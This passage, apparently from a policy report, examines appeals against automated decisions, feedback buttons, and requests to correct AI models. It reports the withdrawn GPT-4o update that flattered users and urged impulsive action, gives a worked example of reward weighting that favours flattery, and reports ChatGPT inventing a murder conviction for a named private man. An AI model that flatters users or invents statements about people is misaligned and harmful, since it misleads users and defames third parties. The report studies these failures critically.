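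The programme still had many of these features years later. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explained that the attorneys looked only for errors they considered "undebatable". They could send a memorandum only if the team's chief and most of its members agreed. The memorandum was feedback in the terms used here, since the judge could ignore it and the Board didn't check whether anyone had corrected the error.

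In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the Board's newer appeals process. Even if the judges corrected all 144, the review changed only about 8 per cent of the sampled drafts. Meanwhile, the court remanded, at least in part, more than 80 per cent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed to it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal, but a review that changed so few drafts probably had little effect on the remand rate.

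A remand doesn't prove that the veteran should have won. Curda found that about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations, and the Board's 2022 annual report states that the court rarely reverses a decision outright. The quality review may therefore have corrected some results without affecting the remand rate. But the programme failed to reduce remands, which was one of its stated goals.

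The experiment doesn't show that appeals are futile. Nobody had asked for these reviews, and the attorneys had no new argument or document from the veteran. The court, which heard from the veteran, found far more fault with the same decisions. It could also make the Board reconsider, and it had no accuracy rate to protect. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered most, but an internal reviewer at Kerr's agency could easily have none of the court's advantages.

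An agency can test its own reviewers in the same way. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal advisory body, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) suggest comparing decisions that reviewers passed as error-free with decisions nobody reviewed. If higher courts send both groups back equally often, the reviewers' standard is probably too low. The report also cites the Veterans' Appeals study, which found that errors were about as common in decisions nobody appealed as in decisions generally.

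### Asking the same model again

Suppose Kerr's agency responds to each appeal by running the application through its model again. Her record still contains 2,900, so the model returns 0.2 again. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning it will repeat every mistake, and the agency could report that it had upheld every decision on review.

Language models are less predictable because their output is usually partly random. If one refuses Kerr nine times out of ten, a rerun might approve her by chance. But if the agency ran it 100 times and took the majority verdict, she would almost certainly lose. Repetition averages out random variation but does not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

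The usefulness of a second review depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first decision-maker. If 10 of a model's 100 refusals are wrong, a reviewer who shares most of the model's blind spots might correct only one of them, while a reviewer with different blind spots might correct nine. Independence alone isn't enough. A coin toss is independent of the model and would reverse about five of the 10 wrong refusals, but it would also approve about 45 of the 90 people who don't qualify.

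A human reviewer may not be independent either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's appeal reviewers have the same policy, training and tools as the system they check. Auditors and users are also both most likely to notice the most obvious mistakes, so a second check may mostly find the same mistakes as the first.

To make a second look more than a repetition, the agency has to change something:

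| What the agency changes | What the second look can now correct | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A refusal that came from random variation | Any mistake the model makes consistently |
| The evidence | Wrong or missing facts, such as Kerr's pay | Faults in the model, such as the one Reid suspects |
| The model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Kerr's wrong pay figure, and faults that both models learned from the same data |
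| The standard | Borderline refusals, if reviewers accept a score of 0.6 | Kerr's refusal, because 0.2 is too low for either standard |

A different model might help Reid, whose record is accurate. But if it approves him, the agency knows only that the two models disagree, and someone still has to work out which is right. A more lenient standard would help some people without showing that the original decision was wrong under the old standard.

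An agency may also change the model without meaning to. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, reran some tests with unchanged settings about five months later. It had requested the model by a general name that didn't fix the version, so it couldn't separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. An agency that uses a general name when it reruns an old application can't be sure it is testing the model that made the decision.

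### Language models as reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers could look up the figures in a draft before passing it to a client. The reviewers were apparently language models, since a prompt set out what each check and each missed error would cost. When the researchers truthfully told them that 30 per cent of drafts contained an error, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers said 3 per cent, although the true share was still 30 per cent, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs.

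Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where they never looked at such a line. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, under the experiment's assumption that each missed error wastes 600 minutes. In an appeals office, the instruction "this system is 97 per cent accurate" might similarly be enough to stop a reviewer opening Kerr's payslip.

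Even a good reviewer, human or AI, can't correct a case they never receive. *Beyond accuracy* tested a procedure that used a model's scores to decide which outputs a person should check, and it warns that oversight depends partly on this sorting. If software decides which appeals a person reads, the appeals it wrongly dismisses need a human reader but won't get one. The study didn't test what reviewers would do with the outputs sent to them.

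Nevada plans to use a language model in unemployment benefit appeals. Currently, a state referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and writes a decision within 30 days. Under the new process, a Google tool would review the hearing material, check the relevant law and draft the ruling, which the referee would have to approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the tool finds relevant passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and bases its answer on them.

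The state's employment department, DETR, tested the tool on old appeals. It sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the department had fixed both problems. The contract requires nine out of ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. A tool that only just met that standard would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals, and claimants' main protection would be the person who signs the ruling.

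DETR expects the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes and the human check to add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple appeal could therefore take longer with the tool. The tool would save the most time on complicated appeals, where a half-hour check also covers the smallest share of the record.

Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that the referees' review of AI drafts will become a formality. Reviewers tend to defer to polished machine output, and a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will seem to be slowing the process down. The danger is real, but Nevada's referees conduct the hearings themselves, which gives them an advantage over an official who sees only a score. DETR could measure how much this helps by slipping drafts with known errors into the referees' work and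 counting how many they catch.

Nevada promises that the project will make outcomes fairer through more consistent use of the law, in a description published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs. Human decision-makers can be inconsistent. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two Social Security judges in the same office, one of whom granted 89 per cent of disability claims and the other 19 per cent. But if the tool misreads a statute, it could repeat the error in every appeal to which the statute applies.

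It isn't clear whether the tool is now drafting rulings in live appeals. The news report, which AP (2026) carried on 10 March, said DETR planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", but Driscoll's column describes it as already rolled out. Neither gives results from live cases.

### AI help for people who object

Claimants can use AI too. In the United States, people with criminal records can often petition to have them cleared, but many who qualify never do. *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (Hsu, 2026) describes an app from the non-profit Rasa Legal that helps eligible people clear their records at an unprecedented pace. The paperwork that stops people from petitioning is similar to the paperwork for an appeal, though a petition, unlike an appeal, doesn't dispute the original decision.

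Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a broader case for this kind of help. Government decisions have become so complicated that courts and the public struggle to understand them, and Caputo argues that AI could make it much cheaper to search a long record and find the assumptions behind a decision. Kerr could give an assistant her whole file and ask why the agency refused her. This could also reduce the unequal use of appeals that worries Huq, if people who now stay silent use the assistant as readily as those who would have appealed anyway.

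AI help has to be good to be useful, and a fluently written draft may still be poor. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance with 450 people who reported illegal posts on an imitation social media site. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the provision that each illegal post broke and explain why. One group had no help. For a second group, the AI recommended one provision and gave a short reason. For a third, it gave arguments for and against several provisions and left them to choose. The researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other for each person who had its help.

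When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation made people faster when it was right, but their written reasons were no better than those of people with no help, and sometimes worse. Participants reported other people's posts, and the experiment didn't measure whether a platform would have acted on the reports. Still, the results suggest that an assistant for someone like Reid should set out several possible grounds for an appeal, including their weaknesses, before drafting anything.

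Easier appeals also mean more appeals. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose Kerr's agency has 20 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on appeals. That makes C 36,000 minutes, enough for 1,200 appeals at 30 minutes each. If AI assistants triple the number to 3,600, the agency must either let the backlog grow by 2,400 appeals a week or cut each review to 10 minutes. Hiring can raise C, but probably not as fast as software can raise V. DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty for *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that appeals need specialists who know the law, so extra staff alone wouldn't have cleared the state's backlog.

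An agency in this position will be tempted to have AI read the appeals that AI helped write. That could work if the software actually reduces L, for example by showing Kerr's payslip next to the payroll figure so that a reviewer sees the conflict at once. Good assistants for claimants could also reduce L, because a clear objection with the right document attached takes less time to check than a handwritten complaint about "the money". But if the software drafts the answer and the reviewer merely signs it, the inequality will appear to hold only because the agency has stopped counting the time a proper review takes.

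The agency can also reduce V by correcting the system. If 60 per cent of the 3,600 weekly appeals come from one fault in the payroll feed, fixing it would leave 1,440, and the same 20 reviewers could spend 25 minutes on each.

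## Tests of feedback buttons and requests to correct a model

Kerr can demand that the agency reverse its refusal, but someone whose video feed keeps filling with gambling clips, or about whom a chatbot has invented a crime, has no refusal to contest. The company offers them a button or a request form, and they usually can't see what happens after they use it. Researchers have therefore tested the buttons by pressing them and recording what the system shows next.

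### Buttons on YouTube and TikTok

*Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is probably the largest such test. Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. It randomly assigned the people who saw this button to five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, the control group, pressing it sent nothing.

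To measure unwanted recommendations, Mozilla paired each video that a participant rejected with every video that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs and marked those in which the new video was too similar to the rejected one. In one example from *Meager and inadequate*, a participant rejected a video about twist endings in horror films and later got one about scary opening scenes from the same channel. Mozilla trained a model on the assistants' judgements to estimate similarity for the remaining pairs.

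YouTube's "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" only 11 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. In the control group, about 2.3 per cent of pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation were too similar, so about 23 of 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a given rejected video. If the reductions apply at that rate, "don't recommend channel" would leave about 13 of those 23, and "not interested" about 20.

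The news article *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the criticism and argued that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work. YouTube has a point, because someone who rejects one political clip may still want others like it, and Mozilla's assistants had to decide which videos were too similar. But "don't recommend channel" has a plain meaning, and it didn't always work either. After participants used it, videos from the rejected channel still made up about 0.1 per cent of their recommendations, compared with about 0.4 per cent in the control group. Most people would expect none. Some participants may have gone back to the channel themselves, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

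*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for the "not interested" button. Each automated account in the study watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then used a single method for 40 rounds to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

| Signal | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
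|---|---:|---:|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched; 30% for new recommendations |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The experiments tested different uses of the same buttons. The automated accounts aimed every click at one topic and watched nothing else between clicks. Mozilla's participants rejected whatever they liked and carried on using YouTube, and some may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected. Persistent clicking may therefore work even where an occasional click makes little difference. The 88 per cent figure is rough because Liu and colleagues ran only five accounts for each method and topic and recorded ten homepage recommendations from each account. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic among the recommendations beside a playing video.

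People also have to find the button. In a survey of American adults that accompanied the experiment, about 44 per cent didn't know "not interested" existed. Mozilla found that its own, more visible button roughly doubled the amount of feedback people gave, after excluding a few very heavy users. But more feedback does little if the platform gives it hardly any weight. One participant complained to Mozilla, "Even when you block certain sources they eventually return."

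Both experiments used YouTube as it was in 2022. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of TikTok, which infers people's interests largely from what they watch. The researchers set up automated accounts and built up an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting on them. They then copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts and had the copies behave differently, so that any difference in their feeds would come from the new behaviour.

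In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copied accounts that kept watching them and 16 per cent for those that skipped them. For those that marked them "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75 per cent, about the same as for accounts with no history. Users have to open the share menu or press and hold on a video to find the "Not Interested" option.

The effect didn't always last. In 15 longer runs, some of the accounts stopped objecting after 200 videos and began watching the topic again. The topic counted as having returned if they then saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept objecting. It returned in 5 of the 15 runs for accounts that had used "Not Interested" and in 11 for accounts that had only skipped the videos. The topic's return is reasonable for someone who has changed their mind about cooking but more worrying for someone trying to give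 up gambling, although betting videos returned less often than the other two topics. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users may get different results because they follow people, like videos and have several interests at once.

At best, these buttons give one person a case correction. The platform shows fewer betting videos to the person who objected but keeps showing them to other people with the same viewing history.

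### How a rating can enter training

Rating a chatbot's reply can affect other users, because the company may use the rating to train the model that everyone uses. Suppose Kerr asks ChatGPT how much she can earn and still get her benefit. It gives her the wrong limit, and she presses the thumbs-down button.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first has to store the rating with Kerr's question and the reply. The rating indicates that something was wrong, but not that the problem was the income limit. The company also removes personal information before training on users' chats. For its older models, it separated chats from user accounts and used a filtering tool to remove some identifying details, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). This protects Kerr's privacy but makes it harder to trace a later change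 in the model back to her complaint.

The company can then turn many ratings into a reward signal, which scores new replies. Companies often do this by training a second model to predict which replies users will like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The language model writes replies to many prompts, and the reward signals score them. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

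The weight on each signal matters a great deal. In an invented example, a chatbot has two possible replies when someone asks about a weak appeal. The honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for how much users like it. The flattering reply, which assures the person of victory, scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

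flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

If the company gives the two signals equal weight, the scores become 0.60 and 0.70, and training will favour flattery even if nobody chose to make the chatbot flatter people.

Before releasing an updated model, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and its own experts try the model. It also runs A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with those of people using the old one. If Kerr's thumbs-down has any influence by this stage, it has slightly changed which kinds of reply the model tends to give. It hasn't given the model the correct income limit, and nobody has sent Kerr a new answer.

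### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the flattery worse. The company presented this as an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. OpenAI had said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

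A few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the company had used in training. If a model has learned to win approval at the expense of honesty, measuring approval again will make it look better. A benefits reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the model is a poor check for a similar reason.

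The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

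The withdrawal was what this report calls a system correction, and a very quick one. Complaints seem to have contributed to it, though OpenAI didn't identify which ones. But neither the April update nor its withdrawal would have resolved Kerr's complaint about the income limit. ChatGPT could have repeated the wrong figure in a friendlier tone after the update, and kept repeating it after the old version returned. Pooled ratings changed the model for everyone, at first for the worse, and nobody had to check whether a particular user was right.

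### False statements about named people

A rating is an especially weak remedy when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, because that person may not be the one who reads it. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

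The second complaint concerned what ChatGPT said about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked it who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, which made it easier to believe. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template answer.

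noyb (2025) then took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false story and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, so that it would give accurate results about Holmen. It also wanted a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

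By then ChatGPT no longer gave the false answer, though the original conversation still existed. noyb attributes the change to web search, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT after Holmen asked his question. Holmen is better off, but web search was a general change to the product and nothing connects it to his complaint, so it wasn't a correction.

Neither case has produced a decision. The Austrian authority tried to settle the first, and OpenAI wrote to the person concerned, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about 19 months after the complaint. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by complaining only about the American company and arguing that the Dublin office did mostly sales work, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission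 took over that case too. noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after the complaint.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the accuracy principle applies to invented statements. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggest that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The claim that Holmen had been convicted would probably appear factual, since the reply gave a place, a date and a sentence. A group of European regulators that examined ChatGPT had already warned that users were likely to take its statements about people as accurate, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

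Formal enforcement against OpenAI in Europe has achieved little so far. Italy's data protection authority fined it 15 million euros in 2024 for breaches that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after, notes that the fine had been the only final European decision about the period when ChatGPT launched. At that point, the court had not published its reasons, and the authority could still appeal.

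Informal pressure has had more effect. When the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training within weeks. These changes applied to many people at once but did not let anyone correct a particular false answer.

### How OpenAI handles requests for correction

The most detailed public account of how OpenAI handles a correction request comes from Canada, where four privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation in May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the company first checks that the information concerns the person asking. It then checks whether the model produces the statement and whether the statement is false. If so, it may try to correct the model by fine-tuning. If that isn't possible, it puts the person's name or other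 details on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about those details or displaying them.

OpenAI has since added two options. When someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, the company can push the model to search the web and use what it finds. It can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking accurate ones.

The first step is a serious obstacle because it determines whether a person's request is considered at all. If several people share a name and OpenAI can't establish which of them the statement is about, it won't correct or block the statement. The company gave the regulators no evidence of how often it matches a request to a person. Someone with an unusual name like Holmen's may have little difficulty, but someone named Maria Garcia might never get past this step.

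The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what its older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, produced about them. The federal commissioner and Quebec's regulator now accept that the newer measures are adequate and treat this part of the complaint as "conditionally resolved". The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta still have a more basic objection, that OpenAI trained its models on personal data from the web without the consent their laws require.

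### What each fix changes

Fixes can change different parts of the system. A filter applies a rule to the model's inputs or outputs and leaves the model unchanged. A web search gives the same model different information. Fine-tuning, model editing, unlearning and retraining all change the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its answers. Model editing tries to alter only the weights behind a particular fact. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch.

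| Fix | What it changes | Main cost | How it could fail in a case like Holmen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A rule about which prompts and replies to block | Blocks true statements too, and perhaps answers about namesakes | The question describes him without using his name |
| Web search | The information the model uses for one answer | A search for each question, and dependence on what is online | The search doesn't run, or finds nothing reliable about a private person |
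| Fine-tuning or editing | The model's weights | Work on each false statement, and tests for damage to other answers | The story returns when someone words the question differently |
| Unlearning | The weights that carry the influence of chosen data | No workable method at present, according to OpenAI | The story was never in the data |
| Retraining | The whole model | By far the most computing power, and a long wait | The new model invents a different story |

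A filter is the quickest of these to apply, but for an ordinary person it can block too much. Holmen didn't ask OpenAI to block every answer about him. A blocklist that does this removes the false story, but it also prevents ChatGPT from giving an accurate answer. For public figures, the option of blocking a single detail avoids this problem.

Web search keeps the accurate answers and makes them easier to check, because ChatGPT can show its sources. OpenAI's own tests suggest that it also reduces errors. When GPT-5 Thinking wrote short biographies, the rate of invented statements was 3.7 per cent without web access and 1.0 per cent with it. But the biographies were of notable people, who are well covered online. A search for a school kitchen worker might return almost nothing, and the model would then have to reply that it has too little information.

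OpenAI also measured how accurately several models answered questions about people without using the web. Accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent, with an average of 41. A person who relies on web search to correct a model's errors about them is therefore at risk of new errors whenever the model answers without searching. Both sets of tests measured general accuracy, so neither shows whether a correction for one person lasts.

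The model's weights contain no single entry where OpenAI could find Holmen's name and delete a conviction. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. The company told the Canadian regulators that the influence of any one piece of data spreads through the model and can't be isolated afterwards, so it can't currently reverse the training. It handles deletion requests by blocking the person's information in replies and leaving it out of future training.

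Unlearning and retraining also address a different problem from Holmen's. They make sense when a model repeats something from its training data, such as a private address. ChatGPT seems to have made up the murders by combining true details with a plausible kind of news story. If OpenAI deleted every document that mentions Holmen and trained a new model, that model might still invent something when asked about him, and it might have fewer accurate facts to work from.

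Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answer directly, so it suits an invented story better. A company could train the model to reply that it has no reliable information about Holmen. This kind of training can work well on the cases a company tests. OpenAI reported that, in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 withheld private or sensitive information 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 100 per cent of the time. But the regulators had no outside confirmation of these figures, and the company had no measure of how often its models disclosed rumours or opinions about people. The regulators' findings on correction also include no success rate for using fine-tuning to remove a single false statement, or for the newer search method.

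### How someone could tell that a report had worked

Asking the chatbot again a few times is a weak test of whether a correction worked, because its replies vary. Suppose the false story still appears in one answer out of 20, independently each time. Someone who asks ten times has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. They would have to ask 59 times to bring that chance below 5 per cent. They would also have to try different wordings, with web search on and off, and start again whenever the company replaced the model.

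The company can run such a test far more easily and, unlike the person, can also compare the system with and without the fix. This matters because an answer may improve for reasons unconnected with the complaint, as in Holmen's case. A useful reply to someone like him might read: "Our model made this statement in 11 of 200 test answers. On 3 June we added a filter. The model then made the statement in none of 200 answers with the filter on, and in 12 with it off. We will repeat the test when we change the model." He would then know what OpenAI had changed, that the change had worked in those tests, and that the fault was still in the model.

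A video platform could do much the same with its buttons. Mozilla needed a control group, and Kaplan and colleagues needed copied accounts, to measure a click's effect, but the platform could compute a person's recommendations with and without the click. It could then report, for example, that it would have recommended 31 betting videos that week but recommended four because of her objection. If the numbers were 31 and 30, she would know that the button had almost no effect.

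The effect of a thumbs-down is harder to report. Once a company has mixed Kerr's rating with many others, it probably can't work out what hers changed. It could still tell her whether anyone read her complaint about the income limit and whether the current model gives the right figure. If nobody read it, the company could at least say so beside the button and direct her to a form that someone does read.

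## Records of appeals against online platforms

Someone in the EU who appeals a platform's decision is better placed than someone who presses a feedback button, because the platform has to decide the appeal and publish how often it reverses its decisions. Lopes, the baker whose photo of a bread knife was removed as an advertisement for weapons, can complain to the platform and then go to an independent body, whose ruling doesn't bind the platform. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies publish many figures on complaints but far fewer on what happened after a ruling.

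### Complaints to the platforms

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission, which enforces the Act, credits it with these reversals. But large platforms handled appeals before the Act, so they would probably have reversed some of these decisions without it.

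Most of these disputes concern the platform's own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their terms and conditions, and very few to remove content reported as illegal. Software usually makes the first decision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

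Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a page on a personal website, adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The largest platforms disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million complaints and had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the decisions, a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent. This total may cover a different mix of services from the Commission's, so the two rates don't establish a trend. The rates for individual services are very far apart:

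| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversal rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

Maynard treats the reversal rate as the closest figure to an error rate that the platforms calculate, but it is not a close approximation. A SHEIN seller might win an appeal by supplying a missing safety certificate, which wouldn't mean the original removal was a mistake. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that many of its users' complaints are hopeless, or that its reviewers rarely disagree with its software.

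The Act lets a platform temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep submitting manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube did this 1,516,915 times in the half-year, more than once for every five complaints it reported, so it evidently considers many complaints hopeless. If the suspended people's complaints were unfounded, the suspensions free reviewers for everyone else, but any of them who had a valid objection lost the ability to object along with their appeal.

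Platforms also decide what counts as an appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* gives the outcomes of appeals by people who disagreed with the result of a report they had made on Tumblr, Automattic's blogging site. Of 161 appeals in the first half of 2025, Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as "invalid". The number of failed appeals could be given as two or 161, depending on whether the invalid ones are included.

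The person appealing also needs a way to make her case. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. On those platforms, Lopes could have disagreed with the removal but couldn't have mentioned that she is a baker. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the Act. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to let users add explanations and evidence, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta has four months to make these changes.

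Ireland's regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the Commission's investigators, so the complaints seem to have helped change the appeals process for everyone in the EU, but the software that removes the photos stays the same.

### Figures that don't match

Platforms publish totals of their moderation decisions every half-year and send a record of each decision to a public EU database. The Commission introduced common templates for the half-yearly reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports that used the templates against the database for eight social media platforms.

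The platforms' reports and the database should agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. Facebook's two figures were within about 7 per cent of each other. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on user content, but the database had 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 19.79 million, but the database had 0.69 million. X reported 20.87 million, and the database had none. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated.

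Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data what caused these differences. Platforms may have made errors, counted differently or interpreted the rules differently. At X, separate teams seem to prepare the two sets of figures. Some numbers are hard to believe whatever the cause. YouTube's report implies that its automated systems catch 0.15 per cent of rule-breaking user content and 99.96 per cent of rule-breaking advertisements.

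The mismatches make it difficult to calculate even basic rates. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of them, or about 7.1 million. It reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative, so users appealed against about 6 per cent of all actions and TikTok reversed 2.8 per cent of all actions. The database has 169 million actions, which would raise those shares to 9 per cent and 4.2 per cent.

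TikTok also reported that 97.6 per cent of the content its automated systems acted against broke its rules, leaving 2.4 per cent that didn't. As explained earlier, genuine reversals can't outnumber mistakes, yet both 2.8 and 4.2 are higher than 2.4. Either the software makes more mistakes than TikTok reported or, more likely, the figures cover different decisions. Some complaints may have concerned removals from earlier months, or posts that TikTok had left up after another user reported them.

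Few outsiders have tested the process. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that campaigns against online abuse, tested it between April 2024 and July 2025 and found "serious deficiencies". Its lawyers selected posts that were very probably illegal. According to HateAid's submission to the German parliament's lobbying register, the test covered 301 reported posts, 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court proceedings. That is enough to find recurring problems but not to estimate an error rate. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025. Most were about poor reasons given for platforms' decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use.

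### Disputes outside the platform

Very few users go beyond an internal complaint. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes that users took to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of them. In the first half of the year, they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of disputes, according to Commission figures covering Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

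The gap may be largely due to what counts as a ruling. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when this certified body received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400 as eligible. Users submit a form free of charge. The centre then asks the platform for the disputed post or other material, and the centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, which is a ruling in the user's favour.

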